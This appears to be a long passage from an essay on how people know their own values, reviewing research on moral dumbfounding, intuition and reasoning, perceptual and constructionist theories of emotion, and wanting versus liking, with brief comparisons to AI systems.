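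Wentworth and Lorell's follow-up compares values to Harry Potter, whom readers can learn about from the books even though he doesn't exist. On this view, people can have evidence about their values even if the evidence doesn't describe any single object in the brain. But people can sometimes change what they value by deciding what to stand for, whereas readers can't change what Harry did by deciding he should have acted differently. The week-long shifts in political attitudes suggest that people do this even when they think they are only reporting their values.

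### Authority without observation

When a man tells his sister that he will look after their mother, he is making a commitment rather than describing his inner state. If he then neglects their mother, his sister will say that he broke his word, not that he misperceived himself. He has authority over the commitment because he is the one who makes it and has to keep it, and he would have that authority even if he were hopeless at explaining his choices or noticing his moods. None of the experiments counts against this, since the voters and the people in the park could still take positions even though they were bad at keeping track of the ones they had taken.

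Moran's critics are right that this kind of authority has limits. The participants who argued for a false answer and still held it a week later had made up their minds. By then they were reporting their views correctly, and were wrong only in believing they had held them all along. A commitment can therefore be a person's own even if it began with a false answer on a stranger's clipboard. A commitment also doesn't guarantee that a person's feelings will follow it. The lawyer could commit herself to making partner and keep that commitment for ten years, but she couldn't make herself glad of the result.

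People can speak with authority about what they stand for, but they learn what motivates and satisfies them largely from evidence, some of which only they have. Researchers have begun to test whether language models can report on their own internal states, but a model could pass those tests without having this sort of authority about its values. To have it, its stated values would have to govern its later behavior.

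## What moral psychology shows about moral judgements and the reasons given for them

People often make moral judgements without any sense of having worked them out. Someone who sees a man kick a dog, for example, knows at once that it is wrong. Psychologists call such a judgement a moral intuition. If intuitions show people their moral values directly, people have good access to those values, even if they explain them badly. But an intuition might instead be another proxy, produced by something that only usually agrees with the person's values, such as what they were scolded for as a child.

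### Haidt's social intuitionist model

For decades, most psychologists who studied morality followed Lawrence Kohlberg, who asked people whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife and studied how they reasoned about it. Kohlberg thought the reasoning produced the verdict. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, argues that the verdict usually comes first. He defines a moral intuition as a judgement that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a good or bad feeling attached and without awareness of having weighed evidence. He considers this a kind of thinking in which only the result reaches consciousness.

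Suppose Anna tells Ben that Robert has treated her badly. Ben feels a flash of disapproval and judges that Robert was in the wrong. If someone asks him why, he looks mostly for arguments that support this judgement. He repeats them to Carla, and if they persuade her, it is by triggering an intuition of her own. She may also come to agree simply because her friends do. Haidt allows that Ben could change his mind alone. He might reason his way to a different verdict, though Haidt thinks this is rare and happens mainly when the initial intuition is weak. He might also imagine Robert's side of the story and have a competing intuition. Usually, though, it takes another person to correct him, because people reasoning in private tend to defend the judgement they have already made rather than weigh both sides impartially.

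Haidt offered the model as a plausible alternative rather than an established fact, and only as a description of how people make moral judgements. He warned that following intuitions can have disastrous results in public policy.

If he is right, Ben's verdict is a better guide to his intuition than his arguments are, but the intuition may still be a poor guide to his values. Ben likes Anna and heard her side first. If he had run into Robert that morning instead, he might have had the opposite intuition with the same values.

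### Julie and Mark

The best-known evidence for the model is *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), an interview study of about thirty students at the University of Virginia. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the students heard the Heinz story, which the researchers expected them to reason about calmly, and two others, one about incest and one about cannibalism, which were expected to provoke strong intuitions. The researchers also asked the students to drink juice that had touched a sterilised cockroach and to sign away their souls.

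In the incest story, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have sex once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out. Many kept their judgement but ended up saying something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong", which the researchers called moral dumbfounding. The interviewer's arguments raised the share of students who said the siblings' behaviour was OK from 20% to only 32%.

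The remaining 68% still disapproved, but this figure includes anyone who had a good reason and was tired of arguing. This small study never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, yet for almost two decades it was the only experimental evidence that dumbfounding happens.

### Did the students have reasons after all?

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that people didn't believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate parts of it from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. The claim that the siblings would keep their secret scored 83 on average, but the claim that sex wouldn't harm their relationship scored only 25. The students also had reasons that the story's happy ending didn't rebut, just as people who condemn drunk driving don't withdraw the criticism when the driver gets home safely.

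Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 students much as the original researchers had. Of the 21 who disapproved, 15 chose a statement saying they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 said they couldn't believe that the siblings' actions would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressured or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if no harm could occur. The interview had affected what they were willing to say much more than what they believed.

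In their last study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason for their judgement. Of 53 students, 14 accepted that the siblings had done no harm and held that breaking a moral norm for fun is acceptable if nobody gets hurt. Only four of these 14 had called the siblings' behaviour wrong. In follow-up interviews, one of the four changed her verdict, one changed her principle, and one said he had only meant to report what society thinks, which left one dumbfounded student out of 53.

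Cillian McHugh and colleagues have defended a weaker version of the original finding. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017), they repeated the interviews with four stories, and in 17% of responses participants admitted having no reason. In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, they reply to Royzman that agreeing with a reason doesn't show that it produced the judgement. Suppose a man turns down a swim because it is too much effort. His friend adds that the beach will be crowded anyway, and the man says "exactly!" He sincerely agrees, but the crowd had nothing to do with his decision.

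McHugh and colleagues therefore asked people, right after the story, to explain their verdict on Julie and Mark in their own words. Separate questions tested whether people endorsed a principle about harm or one about breaking norms. The researchers excluded people from the count only if they had both endorsed one of these principles and mentioned it in their explanation. Everyone eventually chose between saying that nothing was wrong, that it was wrong and they could give a reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of one. The table shows how many chose the last answer.

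| People in the study | No reason, whole sample | After excluding all who endorsed a reason (Royzman's rule) | After excluding only those who also gave it in their own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 20 (18%) | 0 of 14 | 8 of 52 (15%) |
| 111 | 21 (19%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 61 (15%) |
| 502 | 88 (18%) | 9 of 84 (11%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |

Even under Royzman's rule, nine people in the largest study count as dumbfounded, although nobody interviewed them afterwards to see whether they would change their answers. The rule also produces an odd result in the first study, where 12 of the 22 people who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour had endorsed a principle that was supposed to explain why people condemn it.

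McHugh and colleagues also asked whether boxing and contact sports are wrong, reasoning that anyone who condemns the siblings for risking harm should condemn these too. Almost nobody was consistent. The test is harsh, because a person can think that sex between siblings wrecks families without thinking that all risky activities are wrong, and McHugh and colleagues allow that people may hold such narrower principles. Relying on people's own explanations also has a weakness, because if people can't observe what produces their intuitions, as Haidt claims, a worry about harm could produce a verdict in someone who never mentions it.

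The same group later tested people outside the West in *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). There, 17% of 42 Chinese students and 18% of 181 Indian participants judged that the siblings were wrong but said they had no reason for thinking so, which is close to the Western figures. Across four stories, 50% of the Chinese group and 49% of the Indian group gave this answer at least once, as did 39% of 253 people mainly from the Middle East and North Africa, who heard a partly different set of stories. Most of these people had links to universities, so they don't represent their countries. Dumbfounding also isn't limited to sexual taboos. In the Indian and Middle Eastern groups, the story that most often left people without a reason was about killing one person to save five, which philosophers have argued over for decades.

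In a preregistered experiment with 1,686 people, *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023) found that giving people a second mental task made them less likely to offer reasons and more likely to be dumbfounded, but didn't change their verdicts. This fits Haidt's claim that reasons take effort and verdicts don't depend on finding them. It also fits the possibility that people have reasons but need some concentration to put them into words.

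Dumbfounding is real but much less common than the original study suggested. Most people who condemn Julie and Mark can say why, and some of those who can't may be responding to a risk they haven't identified.

### Values attached to actions and values computed from outcomes

*Just wrong?* suggests how someone could come to judge an act wrong without having reasons. For example, a colleague, Sam, repeats something that another colleague said in confidence. The listener feels uncomfortable, changes the subject and is careful around Sam from then on. She has begun to treat Sam's behaviour as wrong without calling it wrong. People repeatedly treat taboo acts as wrong in this way but seldom discuss them, so they get almost no practice at defending a judgement they make often.

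Learning theory offers a more exact account. *Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) argued that moral judgement comes from more than one psychological system. Fiery Cushman's *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013) proposed that the important difference between the systems is what they attach value to. One system values actions directly, based on how those actions have turned out before. The other uses a model of the world to work out what an action would lead to this time, and values the action by its expected outcomes. Researchers on learning call these model-free and model-based systems. Crockett's *Models of Morality* (2013) gave a similar account.

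A standard rule for the model-free system is

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the system learns. Take a child who shoves other children, and suppose that the crying and scolding that follow count as a reward of −10. If α is 0.2 and shoving starts with a value of 0, its value falls to −2 after the first shove and −3.6 after the second. After ten shoves it is about −8.9. By then the child doesn't need to think about anyone crying, because shoving itself feels bad.

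Years later the child, now an adult, considers a philosopher's dilemma. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. The model-based system compares one death with five and favours pushing. The model-free system assigns a strongly negative value to pushing people and a value near zero to standing still, so it favours standing still. The five people on the track don't affect this result, because the rule doesn't take into account what will happen this time. In another version, the bystander can switch the trolley to a side track where it will kill one person. Few people have got into trouble for pulling a switch, so the model-free system assigns little negative value to it. This may be why most people approve of pulling the switch but not of pushing the man.

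Crockett adds another source of resistance, an automatic tendency to recoil from anything that predicts something bad. This tendency can act on thought as well as movement. Someone who plans ahead and first imagines a man falling to his death may abandon that line of thought before considering the five people who would survive.

*Simulating Murder* (Cushman et al., 2012) shows that actions can feel bad even when their outcomes are harmless. Volunteers pretended to harm the experimenter, for example by hitting an artificial leg with a hammer or firing a fake gun. Their blood vessels constricted, a sign of stress, even though they knew nobody would get hurt. The constriction was greater than when they watched someone else do the same things or made similar movements that didn't look harmful.

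The evidence that the two systems explain how people judge dilemmas is more mixed. Across eight studies, Patil and colleagues (2021) found that people who reason better and more deliberately are more likely to favour the option with the least total harm, and that this isn't because they care less about causing harm. Sotala concedes that his account, which ties values closely to feelings, wouldn't have predicted the related finding that less emotional people choose this option more often. But taken together, experiments that try to change people's verdicts by hurrying or distracting them have had no reliable effect. Many people may also refuse to push the man because they believe, after careful thought, that nobody should use another person's body to save others.

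If Cushman and Crockett are right about the people who refuse out of habit, their intuition reflects what pushing has led to in the past. The value they attach to pushing is then a proxy for harm. It is usually a good proxy, because pushing people usually hurts them, and it is quick and hard to talk oneself out of. It becomes misleading in philosophers' thought experiments where the usual connection between the action and its results doesn't hold.

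### Intuition as a trained skill

The philosopher Peter Railton thinks this gives intuition too little credit. In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), he argues that the systems behind people's feelings keep learning about benefits and risks, and can simulate what might happen next without the person noticing. A fast response can therefore be well informed. For example, an experienced nurse may feel uneasy about a patient whose readings are all normal, and be right, because she has picked up on something she learned to notice with hundreds of earlier patients.

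Railton applies this to Julie and Mark by comparing them with siblings who play Russian roulette for fun, survive, and enjoy the experience. Nobody would say that their luck made it a good idea. Someone who disapproves of Julie and Mark may similarly be responding to how badly it could have gone, and the interviewer's reminder that it went well doesn't address that concern. Royzman's finding that people didn't believe the happy ending supports this reading, but it doesn't show that disbelief caused the disapproval. People may have disapproved first and then expected Julie and Mark to suffer for what they did.

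Reasoning can also train intuitions. In *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?*, Fine argues against Haidt that an automatic judgement may result from earlier deliberation. A student who becomes a vegetarian after months of argument may, ten years later, feel revolted by a steak without thinking of any argument. If she struggles to explain why, she will look dumbfounded, but she may simply have forgotten the reasons that produced her revulsion.

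How much to trust an intuition therefore depends on what trained it. The nurse finds out within hours whether her patient got worse. A magistrate who has a feeling about which offenders will reform may never learn what happened to them, so thirty years of experience could make the feeling stronger without making it more accurate. With moral intuitions, people often find out quickly whether their friends approve, but only slowly, if ever, whether they did any good. Lacewing discusses how intuitions could develop into moral expertise and defends a strong connection between intuition and reason, but relies on a narrow conception of expertise. Some restriction of this kind seems right, because the nurse's unease about a patient is no reason to trust her intuitions about Julie and Mark.

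### Why people might benefit from inventing reasons

In *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), Cushman argues that the reasons people make up after acting can still be evidence of what they value. He observes that habits, instincts and social norms all influence what people do, and that each can contain useful information that a person can't state. When people rationalise, they ask what beliefs and desires would have made their action sensible, and then adopt those beliefs and desires. Cushman thinks the function of this is to turn information contained in a habit into a form that people can use in planning.

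Suppose the nurse checks on her patient again and tells herself that he seemed confused. That thought may have had no part in sending her back. But if her habit is well trained, a belief that would justify it has a fair chance of being true. The belief also lets her do things the habit doesn't, such as tell a doctor or look for confusion in other patients.

The same can happen with values. A man who recoils from pushing someone off a footbridge might say afterwards that people aren't tools, though perhaps he had never thought so before. If he later applies the idea elsewhere, for example by objecting when a hospital runs a drug trial without its patients' consent, it has become one of the standards he judges by. His explanation didn't accurately describe why he recoiled, but it helped create a value he now has.

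Rationalising can go wrong if the habit behind a choice is bad. A manager who feels uneasy about applicants with foreign accents may tell herself that they wouldn't fit in with the team, and so turn a prejudice into a hiring policy. Rationalising can also go wrong when no habit or instinct lies behind the supposed choice. In the choice blindness experiments, people defended moral answers that an experimenter had secretly reversed, so their arguments couldn't have drawn on any habit or instinct that produced those answers. Cushman's argument requires only that rationalising is useful on the whole, and nobody has measured how often the reasons people invent are good.

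### When intuition and reflection disagree

A man grew up in a church that condemned homosexuality and left it at twenty. At fifty, he believes there is nothing wrong with his son's marriage to another man and defends it to his relatives, but he still feels a twinge of disapproval when the couple kiss. Haidt would say that he has a dual attitude, in which a person states the view they reasoned their way to while the old intuition persists underneath. The twinge is good evidence of what his church taught him, and it may never go away. But it is weak evidence of his values, because it has almost no effect on what he does. It would be stronger evidence if he kept finding excuses not to visit the couple.

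An intuition can be sincere, immediate and decades old and still conflict with what a person stands for. Some intuitions may come from evolution rather than experience, and philosophers dispute whether that should make people trust them less. Reflection cannot always settle which intuitions express a person's values. Sotala points out that when someone resolves a dilemma, the losing intuition may become weaker, which could affect how they resolve the next one. Two people who start with the same intuitions could end up endorsing different values if they considered euthanasia and abortion in a different order.

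Sometimes a person's intuition is a better guide than their reasoning. In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett discusses the point in Mark Twain's novel where Huck decides to turn in Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner, and he can't think of a counterargument. Then two men looking for runaways ask him who is on his raft, and he finds himself lying to protect Jim. He concludes that he is weak and wicked. If Huck had listed his values that night, he would have left out his loyalty to Jim, although he had just acted on it.

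## Whether feelings show people directly what is good or bad

Huck Finn had no argument against handing Jim over, but he couldn't bring himself to do it. Some philosophers think that feelings like his are a way of noticing what is good or bad, much as sight is a way of noticing colours. If they are right, people can be aware of values directly, through feelings that present things as good or bad without any inference.

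### Feeling as a kind of perception

The German philosopher Max Scheler held a strong form of this view in the 1910s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Scheler* (2011), he thought that people "see" the beauty of a painting just as they see its colours, and that a thing has value for people before they perceive or know it. He also thought that feeling reveals how values rank, from pleasure at the bottom through utility, vitality and culture to holiness at the top. On his view, someone who gives up ice cream for their health feels that health ranks higher, rather than deducing it from a principle. Scheler accepted that cultures disagree about which things are holy, but denied that they disagree about whether the holy ranks above the vital. Many people feel no such ranking, which is a difficulty for his claim that feeling reveals it.

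Mark Johnston's *The Authority of Affect* (2001) defends a more modest version. By "affect" Johnston means being drawn to things or repelled by them, which he thinks typically comes before emotions such as fear and pride. He imagines having a strong urge to turn doorknobs anticlockwise, with no interest in opening doors or in how the knobs feel. Someone might act on this urge all day and still wonder why. Johnston contrasts this with an addict whose internet chess is ruining his life. The addict wishes he could stop, but he understands why he plays, because chess appeals to him. Johnston's explanation is that affect has shown the addict something good about chess, whereas the other urge shows nothing good about doorknobs.

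A person can believe that something is worthwhile without feeling its appeal. Johnston describes a lecturer who is teaching the philosophy of sport for the eighth time and begins to hear his own words as if overhearing a stranger at a bus station. He still believes the course is good for his students, but he has to force himself to finish. Similarly, on her first morning as a partner, the lawyer may have been able to list the advantages of her new job without finding any of them appealing.

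Johnston's main opponents are projectivists, who think that people project their feelings onto a world that is neutral in itself. A projectivist might say that carcasses seem disgusting to us because our ancestors caught fewer infections if rotting carcasses revolted them. Johnston replies that the same history also fits the idea that carcasses really are disgusting and our ancestors survived because they noticed this. He also thinks projectivists misdescribe how people disagree. If a tea gives one drinker pleasant hallucinations and has no effect on anyone else, the drinker concludes that it works only on them. But someone who finds a landscape beautiful when others are unmoved will think that somebody is making a mistake.

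In *Sensing values?*, a reply to Johnston, Wedgwood (2001) argues that projectivists may be able to explain all this equally well. A projectivist could say, for instance, that the chess addict understands his desire because it fits with other things he enjoys, while the urge to turn doorknobs fits with nothing. Wedgwood adds that affect might reveal values without being a literal way of sensing them.

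Tappolet (2016), in *Emotion and Perception*, argues that emotions represent things as fearsome, shameful or admirable in roughly the way that vision represents them as blue. A visitor to a zoo may feel intense fear of a tiger while knowing that the bars are solid, just as two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them. A small child can fear a dog without having the concept of danger. Fear also comes in degrees that can match the threat, so a furious bull might call for more fear than an irritated cow.

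### What "without inference" means

None of these philosophers thinks feelings are infallible. Tappolet says emotions can be mistaken, and Johnston allows for sentimentality and distorting moods. They also don't think a feeling has to be untaught to show directly what is good or bad. Johnston compares a beginner, who has to work out that a chess position is a forced stalemate in three moves, with a master who can just see it. The master probably learned by reasoning as the beginner does, until the steps became unnecessary.

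"Without inference" means that a person doesn't derive the judgement from their other beliefs. Someone who tastes a brandy's astringency and judges the brandy astringent isn't treating the taste as evidence. Johnston thinks they form the judgement from their awareness of the astringency, which is what makes the judgement true. Similarly, a listener who finds a cellist's tone ravishing is judging the tone, not speculating about its effect on listeners.

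This definition allows a feeling to be direct even if the brain does a lot of processing to produce it. Vision works out distance from two flat images, but a person who sees a chair three metres away hasn't inferred anything. So Johnston and Tappolet can accept that unconscious interpretation lies behind a feeling. But this also makes their view less useful for contrasting people with AI systems. A reward model, which scores answers during AI training, doesn't derive its scores from beliefs either, and nobody concludes that it is in contact with value. A defender of the contrast therefore has to rely on the feeling itself, or find a stronger sense in which feelings are direct.

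It is hard to find a stronger sense in which emotions give direct access to value. Tappolet concedes that emotions give less direct access to the world than the senses do, since a person has to see, remember or imagine something before fearing it. She also accepts that goals, moods and culture influence emotions far more than they influence eyesight. Whiting argues in *Are emotions perceptual experiences of value?* that people always perceive in some particular way, such as by sight or touch, and that emotions have no equivalent. Tappolet also discusses an objection from Michael Brady. Someone who fears a spider they know to be harmless seems to be under some pressure to change either the fear or the belief, but it would make no sense to tell a person to stop seeing the lines in the illusion as unequal.

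### One racing heart, three experiences

Some psychologists, most famously James Russell and Lisa Feldman Barrett, doubt that people have ready-made feelings of fear or guilt. They defend constructionism about emotion, the view that the brain makes emotions by using learned concepts to categorise bodily and situational signals. The raw material is core affect, Russell's term for how pleasant and how worked up a person feels at any moment. An emotion concept is what the person has learned about a kind of episode, such as what tends to cause fear and what frightened people do. The brain categorises by using such a concept to make sense of core affect in a particular situation.

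A singer might wait in the wings on three evenings with her heart beating 120 times a minute. On Monday she remembers forgetting the words at her last concert, experiences the pounding as fear, and rehearses the second verse. On Tuesday she has spotted an old friend in the front row, so she experiences the same pounding as excitement and wants the curtain to go up. On Wednesday half the chorus has flu and she has been shivering since lunch, so she takes her racing heart as a symptom and looks for a chair. On the constructionist view, categorising the pounding as fear is part of what makes Monday's experience fear, rather than a way of naming an emotion that was already complete.

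People can also get the category wrong. In *How Emotions Are Made* (2017), Barrett recalls going on a date as a graduate student and feeling her face flush and her stomach flutter. She decided that she must be attracted to the man after all, but she was coming down with flu.

Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer tried to produce such cases in the laboratory in 1962. They told 184 male students that they were testing how a vitamin affected vision, then injected most of them with adrenaline and the rest with salt water. Some of those who got adrenaline knew it would make their hearts pound, while others knew nothing about side effects or expected the wrong ones. Each student then waited with an actor who either played with paper aeroplanes or became furious about an insulting questionnaire. Schachter and Singer predicted that students who couldn't explain their pounding hearts would take on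 the actor's mood.

The results were weaker than their fame suggests. With the playful actor, students who knew what to expect rated their mood at 0.98 on a scale from −4 (angry) to 4 (happy), while those who knew nothing rated it at 1.78. But students who received only salt water scored 1.61, which was not reliably different from 1.78. With the angry actor, every group reported being more happy than angry. In 1979 Gary Marshall and Philip Zimbardo tried and failed to reproduce the result with the playful actor. Christina Maslach, who used hypnosis to produce unexplained arousal, found that people disliked it whatever the actor's mood. In a 1983 review, Rainer Reisenzein concluded that arousal from another source can intensify an emotion if people misattribute it, but he found little support for the larger theory.

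Maslach's result suggests that interpretation doesn't fully determine how a bodily state feels. If an unexplained pounding heart tends to feel bad even in cheerful company, the unpleasantness doesn't come from the category a person picks for it.

### Looking for emotions in the body

If fear were a distinct state that people detect, it might leave a distinct trace in the body. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* by combining 202 laboratory studies that provoked emotions and measured responses such as heart rate, blood pressure and sweating. The studies included more than 8,400 people, according to Medical Xpress (2018). The body usually reacted, with average increases on 59.4% of the measures across the emotions, but the pattern of changes didn't clearly distinguish one emotion from another.

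The studies also disagreed about what happens in any one emotion. To see whether this was more than chance, Siegel and colleagues calculated

I² = 1 − (k − 1)/Q,

where k is the number of results and Q adds up how far each lies from the average, with more weight for larger studies. If only chance made the results differ, Q would be about k − 1 and I² about zero. Suppose that 21 studies of heart rate in anger give a Q of 40. Then I² is 1 − 20/40, so about half of the variation is more than chance. The real figure was at least 30% for 54% of the effects. The method of provoking the emotion, such as showing a film or asking people to imagine a scene, explained little of this.

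Two studies from their table, both by Robert Levenson, Paul Ekman and colleagues, show why the question stayed open for so long. In the first, from 1990, heart rate rose clearly in anger (an effect of 0.86, where 0 means no change) and hardly at all in disgust (0.07). The second, from 1992, tested people in West Sumatra and found smaller effects in the same order (0.28 and 0.03). Sadness also raised heart rate, with effects of 0.70 in the first study and 0.27 in the second, so heart rate in Sumatra distinguished anger from disgust but not from sadness. Skin temperature did separate anger (0.47) from fear (−0.10) in the 1990 study, and defenders of bodily signatures point to results like this.

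Levenson has suggested that emotions induced in the laboratory may be too weak to show a clear bodily pattern. This is a reasonable concern, since ethics rules limit how much fear researchers can induce. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* partly addresses it. The paper describes a study in which people going about their daily lives were asked what they felt whenever their heart activity changed sharply while they were still. The recurring bodily patterns differed from person to person, and so did the emotion words that went with them.

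### Looking for emotions in the brain

Early brain-imaging researchers hoped to match each emotion to its own brain area, such as the amygdala for fear. *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* reports that in one large meta-analysis, every area that responded to one emotion also responded to at least one other. *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation* agrees that probably no single area is dedicated to anger, but argues that anger could still have a distinctive pattern of activity across many areas, which older methods would have missed. Its experimenters asked method actors to bring on nine emotional states in a scanner. A computer program then identified the states well above chance, even in actors whose scans it hadn't trained on.

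The strongest result of this kind comes from *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* (Wager, Kang and colleagues, 2015), which used 148 imaging studies with 2,159 participants to build a statistical model of where brain activity tended to peak in fear, anger, disgust, sadness and happiness. The model correctly identified the emotion in 66% of studies when tested on ones not used to build it, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was highest for fear (86%) and lowest for anger (43%). Fear studies mostly used pictures while sadness studies often used memories, so the model might have been detecting the method, but accuracy was still 61% after the researchers controlled for this.

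Both camps can use this result. If emotions were only labels that people put on the same few ingredients, it would be surprising for a model to recover those labels from brain activity recorded in laboratories that used different methods. But Barrett and her co-authors interpret the result as evidence against brain systems dedicated to single emotions. The amygdala and insula were likely to be active in all five emotions, and the distinctive patterns spanned areas involved in memory, perception and attention. The model also classified whole studies, which average over many people and moments, so the typical pattern for fear studies may not occur in any particular frightened person.

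Constructionists also object to how such programs learn. Researchers decide in advance which episodes count as anger, choose typical examples and train the program to tell them from typical examples of fear. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* examined data on brains, bodies and reported experience, and compared programs trained with emotion labels with programs that grouped the data without them. The groups found without labels mostly didn't match the emotions. This shows that the familiar categories aren't the most obvious divisions in the data, though they may still be real, just as mammals are a real category that a program sorting animals by size and colour would miss.

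### The case for inherited emotions

Jaak Panksepp made the opposing case from decades of research on animals. He argued that mammals share seven emotional systems deep in the brain. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) lists them as play, panic/grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care. When researchers stimulate these regions electrically, animals produce organised behaviour such as flight or attack. They will also work to switch the stimulation off at some sites and on at others, which is hard to explain if it only moves their muscles. Young rats that have lost the cortex, the brain's outer layer, still play.

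Constructionists accept that these circuits exist but deny that they are circuits for emotions. A frightened rat may freeze, run or bite, and each behavior has its own circuitry, so constructionists see no reason to call any one of them the fear circuit. Joseph LeDoux, whose research on rats did much to make the amygdala famous, now calls such systems defensive survival circuits and uses the word "fear" only for a conscious experience.

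Human cases are harder to dismiss. In 1999 Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues described a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression. Soon after her doctors switched on one of the electrodes in her brain, she began to cry and spoke of guilt, uselessness and not wanting to live. These feelings passed within about ninety seconds of the doctors switching it off. Panksepp's supporters can say that the current set off a sadness system. A constructionist can answer that it produced intense displeasure, which she interpreted using concepts she already had. On either view, her feelings made her life seem worthless although nothing in it had changed. A perceptual theorist would call this the emotional equivalent of a hallucination, and current in the visual cortex can indeed make people see flashes that aren't there.

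Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported in 2013 on three people who had lost their amygdalas to a rare disease. One of them, S.M., was known for showing no fear of snakes, haunted houses or even a man with a knife. When the three inhaled air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which makes people feel that they are suffocating, all of them panicked. This counts against the idea that fear requires the amygdala. It also supports the idea that some terror needs very little learning, because S.M. had no frightening memories of suffocation to draw on.

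Research across cultures is similarly divided. In 1971 Ekman and Wallace Friesen reported that Fore people in Papua New Guinea, who had little contact with outsiders, matched photographs of faces to emotional stories much as Americans would. But when Maria Gendron and colleagues asked Himba people in Namibia to sort faces into piles of their own choosing, the piles didn't match the American categories. Alan Cowen and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to identify 16 facial expressions in six million videos from 144 countries, and found that the links between expressions and situations were about 70% the same across world regions. Barrett objected that the network had learned its labels from people who already shared a set of emotion concepts, so it might have imposed those concepts on everyone else.

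In 2025 Kristina van Heijst, Mariska Kret and Annemie Ploeger tried to reconcile basic emotion theories with constructionism in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*. They concluded that basic emotion theories are about emotions, while constructionism is about feelings. Barrett and 15 colleagues rejected this in a reply subtitled *More Than a Feeling*, arguing that their constructionist theory also covers bodily changes and actions. The proposed reconciliation would count against the idea that feelings show people directly what is good or bad, because it would assign the inherited part of emotion to processes that people may not feel, and learned concepts would determine the part they do feel.

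### What is left if emotions depend on concepts

Tappolet mentions the only survivor of an avalanche, who feels guilty although she believes she has nothing to feel guilty about. If guilt is like sight, she is experiencing something like an optical illusion. If constructionists are right, she feels terrible and interprets that feeling using a concept of guilt she learned from other people, perhaps in a family that treated good luck as something to apologise for. On that view, her guilt doesn't show her anything directly, even though she feels it at once and can't argue herself out of it.

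Johnston answers this kind of argument with an example from poker. A player has to know the game to see that an opponent is bluffing, but the bluff is real, and learning the game helps the player notice it. Similarly, the singer's concept of fear may help her notice a real danger of forgetting the words. Constructionism therefore doesn't refute the view that emotions reveal values, but it does rule out defending the asymmetry claim by saying that human feelings are free of learned concepts while an AI system's verdicts are full of them.

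Valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state, is a better candidate for an unmediated feeling. Newborns relax their faces at sugar and grimace at bitter liquids before they can have learned any emotion concepts. Valence also shows up in the body more consistently than fear or anger does. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* reports that facial muscle activity and the startle reflex follow valence, while sweating and pupil size follow arousal. Joshua Jackson and colleagues (2019) compared emotion words in 2,474 languages and found large differences in which emotions people group together, but valence and arousal helped to organise the vocabulary everywhere.

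Valence carries very little information, though. The lawyer felt flat on her first morning as a partner, but she couldn't tell from the feeling what it was about. Even the connection between valence and the body may be indirect, since the brain seems to estimate the body's condition rather than sense it directly. If people did sense directly that something was bad, they would still have to work out what it was and why it was bad.

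### When wanting and liking come apart

Kent Berridge's experiments show that valence has separate parts, including what he calls liking and wanting. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as babies do, and Berridge uses these reactions to measure liking. Wanting is the pull that makes an animal go and get something. Most researchers once thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. In the late 1980s, Berridge and Terry Robinson studied rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine. The rats no longer wanted food and would have starved surrounded by it, but they still liked sugar, licking their lips as much as ever when the researchers put it in their mouths.

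Wanting can also occur without liking. Robinson and Berridge argue that addictive drugs make the wanting system oversensitive, so an addict may crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less. Such a craving is close to a real case of Johnston's doorknob urge. It is a poor guide to what is good for the person, and liking seems to be a better one.

Berridge and a different colleague, Mike Robinson, published an experiment in 2013 with the opposite result. Rats learned that a lever appearing in their cage meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they would shrink away from it. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies crave salt, a state they had never been in before. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, although every taste of salt they could remember had been disgusting. The rats wanted what their bodies needed before they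 had any chance to like it. An observer who relied only on their past pleasures would have concluded that salt was bad for them.

People's values can differ from both what they want and what they like. A father who gets up at four in the morning for a sick child doesn't enjoy it, and he may feel a much stronger urge to stay in bed. He gets up because he cares about the child, and if he noticed himself starting not to care, he would want to do something about it. Johnston makes a similar point about revulsion at injuring others. Someone who feels it wants to avoid hurting people even if the revulsion fades, and so has a reason to keep it, whereas an urge to turn doorknobs gives nobody a reason to keep the urge. A value, as a lasting standard, also gives people a reason to maintain it, which neither wanting nor liking does by itself. Wanting and liking are usually good proxies for what a person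 values, but there is no single rule for which to trust when they disagree.

Liking need not be conscious. Piotr Winkielman, Berridge and Julia Wilbarger (2005) flashed happy or angry faces at people too briefly for them to notice. Thirsty people poured and drank more of a new drink after the happy faces, but reported no change in how they felt. If that is right, some of valence's effects on people don't depend on their feeling that something is good or bad.

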